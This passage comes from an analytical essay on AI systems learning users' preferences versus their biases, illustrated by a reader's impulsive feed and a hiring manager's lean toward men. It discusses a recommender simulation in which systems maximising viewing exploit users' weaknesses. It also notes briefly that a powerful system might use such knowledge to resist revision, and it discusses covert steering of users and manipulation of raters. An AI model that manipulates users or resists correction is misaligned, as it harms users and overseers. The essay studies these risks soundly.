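How well asking the user works depends a lot on when the system asks. Suppose that an unwanted post does the reader 10 units of harm, missing a post he wants does 4, and answering a question does 1. If p is the probability that he would reject a post on reflection, showing it does 10p units of harm on average and withholding it does 4(1 − p). If he answers accurately, asking does 1 unit of harm, so it is the least harmful option when p is between 0.1 and 0.75. But late at night he might say yes to half the posts he would reject on reflection. Asking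 then does 1 + 5p units of harm on average, and is the least harmful option only when p is between 0.2 and 0.33. He would do better to answer in the morning for the whole week's posts.

The manager's case is easier to fix. If she values site experience, she can add it to the points as a separate item, and women who have it will benefit too. She then loses very little if the system leaves sex out of the ranking, provided it tells her it has done so.

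### Is it dangerous for a system to know a person's biases?

A system has to know something about the reader's weakness to ask him at the right moment or help him change. Gorman and Armstrong argue that such knowledge is dangerous. To achieve its own goals, a system that knows only what people want has to offer them something of value, while one that knows only their irrationalities has to exploit them. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, concludes that systems do better to learn "preferences (labelled as preferences)" than "biases (labelled as biases)".

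Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the argument with a simulated recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video relate to what people enjoy, such as genre and storyline, and five to tricks that keep them watching, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user finishes the video is

P(watch) = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

Here Δ_R is the distance between what the user enjoys and what the video offers, and Δ_p is the distance between the tricks that work on the user and the tricks in the video. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to the user, and doing something else is worth 0. Tricks therefore make the user more likely to watch but don't make watching more valuable to them.

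In an invented example, a system chooses between two videos for a user. The first suits the user's tastes very well (Δ_R² = 0.035), but its tricks mostly don't work on them (Δ_p² = 0.74). The user finishes it 46% of the time and gains 6.5 when they do, for an average gain of 3.0. The second suits the user's tastes moderately well, and its tricks work moderately well on them (0.13 for each). The user finishes it 77% of the time and loses 3 when they do, for an average loss of 2.3. A system that maximises viewing picks the second video.

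These figures are close to the simulation's averages over 150 users. A system with complete information about its users got them to watch about 77% of the time and left them worse off by 2.4. One that always chose the video they would most enjoy got them to watch only 46% of the time, but left them better off by about 3.

The simulation also shows the limits of keeping a system ignorant. A recommender that knew only the user's preferences did the least harm at first, then did more as it learned which tricks worked. One that began with only the irrationalities did less harm as it learned the user's tastes. Both moved towards the same loss of 2.4, as did one that began with no knowledge of the user. In the long run, the harmful systems differed from the helpful one in their goal, which was to maximise viewing. The label "bias" is more useful to a system that is trying to help the reader than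 to one maximising viewing, which can exploit his craving without the label, just by predicting his clicks.

Gorman and Armstrong's warning is more serious while a system is still being developed. Designers will probably have to try normative assumptions, see what the system does and revise them. If the system becomes powerful before they finish, it may resist further revision, and knowing people's weaknesses would help it do so.

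Correcting for a bias sometimes requires measuring it. If the firm's points are sound, the system can rank candidates on points alone, without estimating the manager's lean of 0.49. But if the points include her interview ratings, and she rates men 0.3 points too high, leaving sex out of the formula won't remove that error, so somebody has to estimate it and subtract it. A developer could use the estimate only to adjust the ratings, and keep it away from any part of the system that is rewarded for holding people's attention. This matters more for the reader's feed than for the shortlists, because a program that ranks applicants gains nothing by exploiting the manager's lean.

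### Letting meta-preferences set the weights

A system that knows about a reaction still has to decide how much weight to give it. Armstrong has outlined a research agenda that would base this decision on the person's own meta-preferences. It starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons in someone's mind between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Armstrong acknowledges that counting these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption. Counting them this way avoids the impossibility result he proved with Mindermann because it relies on a person's mental processes as well as their behavior.

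The system would identify partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, since long ones might create preferences instead of revealing existing ones. It would estimate how strongly the person holds each preference, group similar ones and extend them to new situations. It would then add them up into a single utility function that scores whole states of the world. Meta-preferences would raise or lower the weights of other preferences. To prevent circularity, each meta-preference could refer only to preferences below it.

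The manager's meta-preferences could set c, the weight an assistant gives her lean when acting for her. For example, suppose c is 1 − s, where s is the strength of her wish to be rid of the lean. If s is 0.9, a woman who leads by 0.3 points before the lean is counted comes first, but if s is 0.3, the man stays ahead.

Under Armstrong's proposal, a higher-level preference doesn't automatically override a lower-level one. A strong love for a particular person can outweigh a weak wish to meet some formal standard, so the method could favor Huck's loyalty over his principles if the principles mattered less to him. The proposal also allows for reactions that people endorse only in part. For example, people want a roller coaster to feel somewhat dangerous, but they don't want to be too frightened to get on.

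One sympathetic critic, an alignment researcher, doubts that using so many hand-designed parts is a good idea. In image recognition, large models with a lot of computing power overtook systems built from features people understood, and the same may happen in value learning. Language models' progress since then supports this, because they learned much of what people mean by "bias" without anyone specifying the steps.

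His objection to meta-preferences is harder to answer. He points out that people are unreliable about how their own preferences should be combined, and that acting on some of what they say would be disastrous. The manager might say that she wants to trust her professional judgement more. But her sense that the man is "a slightly better fit" feels to her like professional judgement, so a system that took her at her word would strengthen the lean she rejects. The critic also worries that a system trained purely to predict people would end up describing them in such fine detail that the description contained nothing like values. Another commenter replied that people learn each other's values even though no two brains store ideas in the same way. That is reassuring about everyday cases, but people who agree on those can still disagree about unfamiliar ones.

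### Standards and values in place of preferences

Tan and colleagues would rely less on preferences. They argue that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant still learns what each user prefers, but treats this as separate from how it ought to help. It doesn't assume that a preference shown in one context holds in another. When options are hard to compare, it informs the user and leaves the choice to them. Because someone's values can take priority over their immediate requests, it might dissuade an angry user from hurting somebody, and might refuse to do the harm itself.

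This approach makes the manager's case much simpler, because the system can act without first settling whether her leaning is a preference or an error. Drawing up a shortlist is a recruiter's job, and a good recruiter judges men and women by the same criteria whether or not the client would like that. The approach helps less in the case of the reader, because people disagree about whether a good assistant would hand over an infuriating article at midnight.

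Somebody also has to set the standards. Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate them, but they recognize that simply following the majority is dangerous. If most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system that learns from their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. Tan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people the harm would affect, who also tend to know more about it. This safeguard is essential because respectable standards can be unjust, as they were in Huck's town, where they required people to return Jim to slavery.

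Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, propose asking people directly about their values. They define a value, roughly, as what someone pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. In their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people about what matters to them in a particular situation. Participants then vote on whether moving from one value to another would be a gain in wisdom, and these votes link the values into a graph.

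The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top, although nobody had designated these people as experts. Some participants came to endorse values that others had judged wiser than their own.

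Feeling well represented is a reason to accept a process, but it doesn't show that the resulting values are right. The manager would say in the interview that she attends to candidates' qualifications, so her lean would never enter the graph and nobody would have to remove it. But the interview wouldn't reveal that her reading of those qualifications is skewed. One reader of the proposal said that a system that pushed hard for high ratings on any list of values would still have an incentive to manipulate the raters.

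### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and both address the difference between what users ask for and what they would approve of. In Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) regard a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if it is the kind that the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said that they want to improve. Askell and colleagues write that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, whom we return to without feeling compelled. They also warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

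OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new version's warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which could lead to paternalism or worse. The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made.

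The Model Spec has an example very close to the reader's case, in which a user tells the model not to let him order sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should ask him once and place the order if he confirms, but it shouldn't ask at all if he wants cupcakes for his child's class. Mowshowitz objects that people should be able to set rules for themselves that take considerable effort to undo. The calculations about the reader support his objection, because the answer to a single question during a craving is unreliable.

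Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities they have mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. The system could likewise give the manager a shortlist with a note that the ranking ignores sex and gives extra points for site experience.

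Anthropic's test for reliance is hypothetical, so if we extended it to the manager, it would count against her leaning even before she had seen her record. OpenAI's approach would instead be to show her the record and let her decide. Both approaches work best when the user has already said something about the reaction, as the man with the sweet tooth has. Neither company explains how to recognise a reaction that a user would reject but has never mentioned. The documents also describe aims rather than results. Askell and colleagues say that Claude may not always live up to theirs, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

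### Paternalism

An adult who clicks on an infuriating post has made a choice. If a system overrides that choice because it assumes he would disapprove of it later, it treats him like a child. The system may also be wrong that he would disapprove. Like Joe in the cafeteria, he might value an occasional unplanned pleasure and have no settled view about which of his moods he should act on.

If the reader has asked for limits, the system can reply that it is enforcing his own rule. Showing him what he clicks on isn't neutral either, because it puts tonight's impulse ahead of this morning's request. Mowshowitz's firmer commitments also leave the reader in control, since he decides whether to make one. For example, a rule that he could cancel with a day's notice would protect him from a craving without binding him permanently.

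This reply doesn't work when the system has only predicted his disapproval. Armstrong expects that people will often say no when a machine tells them what they really prefer. He suggests involving them in working out the answer, but also raises the possibility of subtly steering them towards it once designers are confident that it is safe. A reader of the agenda objected that people who discovered the steering would trust the system less. A deeper problem is that steering removes people's refusals, which are some of the best evidence that the system has misunderstood them.

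### Harm that the user's approval doesn't remove

If the manager has reflected on her preference for men and approves of it, a system that serves her considered values will keep passing over better-qualified women. Armstrong accepts this consequence. Under his research agenda, a bigoted person's utility function will be bigoted, although the process should filter out anything based on a factual mistake. He would deal with the rest later, when combining different people's utility functions, perhaps by removing preferences for others to do badly. But her shortlist affects applicants now, and this step might not remove her preference for men, since she can hold it without wanting women to do badly.

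Tan and colleagues' role-based standards handle this case better, because a good recruiter's duties to applicants don't depend on the client's approval. Anthropic's document supports a similar approach. Askell and colleagues generally rank being ethical above being helpful, and they ask Claude to consider people it isn't working for. In a negotiation, for instance, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. Applicants are in a similar position, because the system's work affects them even though they aren't its clients.

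Critics could object that the developer's morality then decides everything and the user's endorsement is irrelevant. This is largely true where other people would be harmed, which is a good reason to give those people a say in the standards. Endorsement still matters elsewhere. The manager's approval can settle whether shortlists should favour site experience or a better degree, but not whether a woman who leads by 0.3 points should lose her place to a man.

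The reader's anger also affects other people. His clicks help determine what they see, and he may sometimes send abusive replies to strangers. Those strangers would have just as much reason to complain if he came to approve of his outrage, even though the system would then have less reason to protect him from it.
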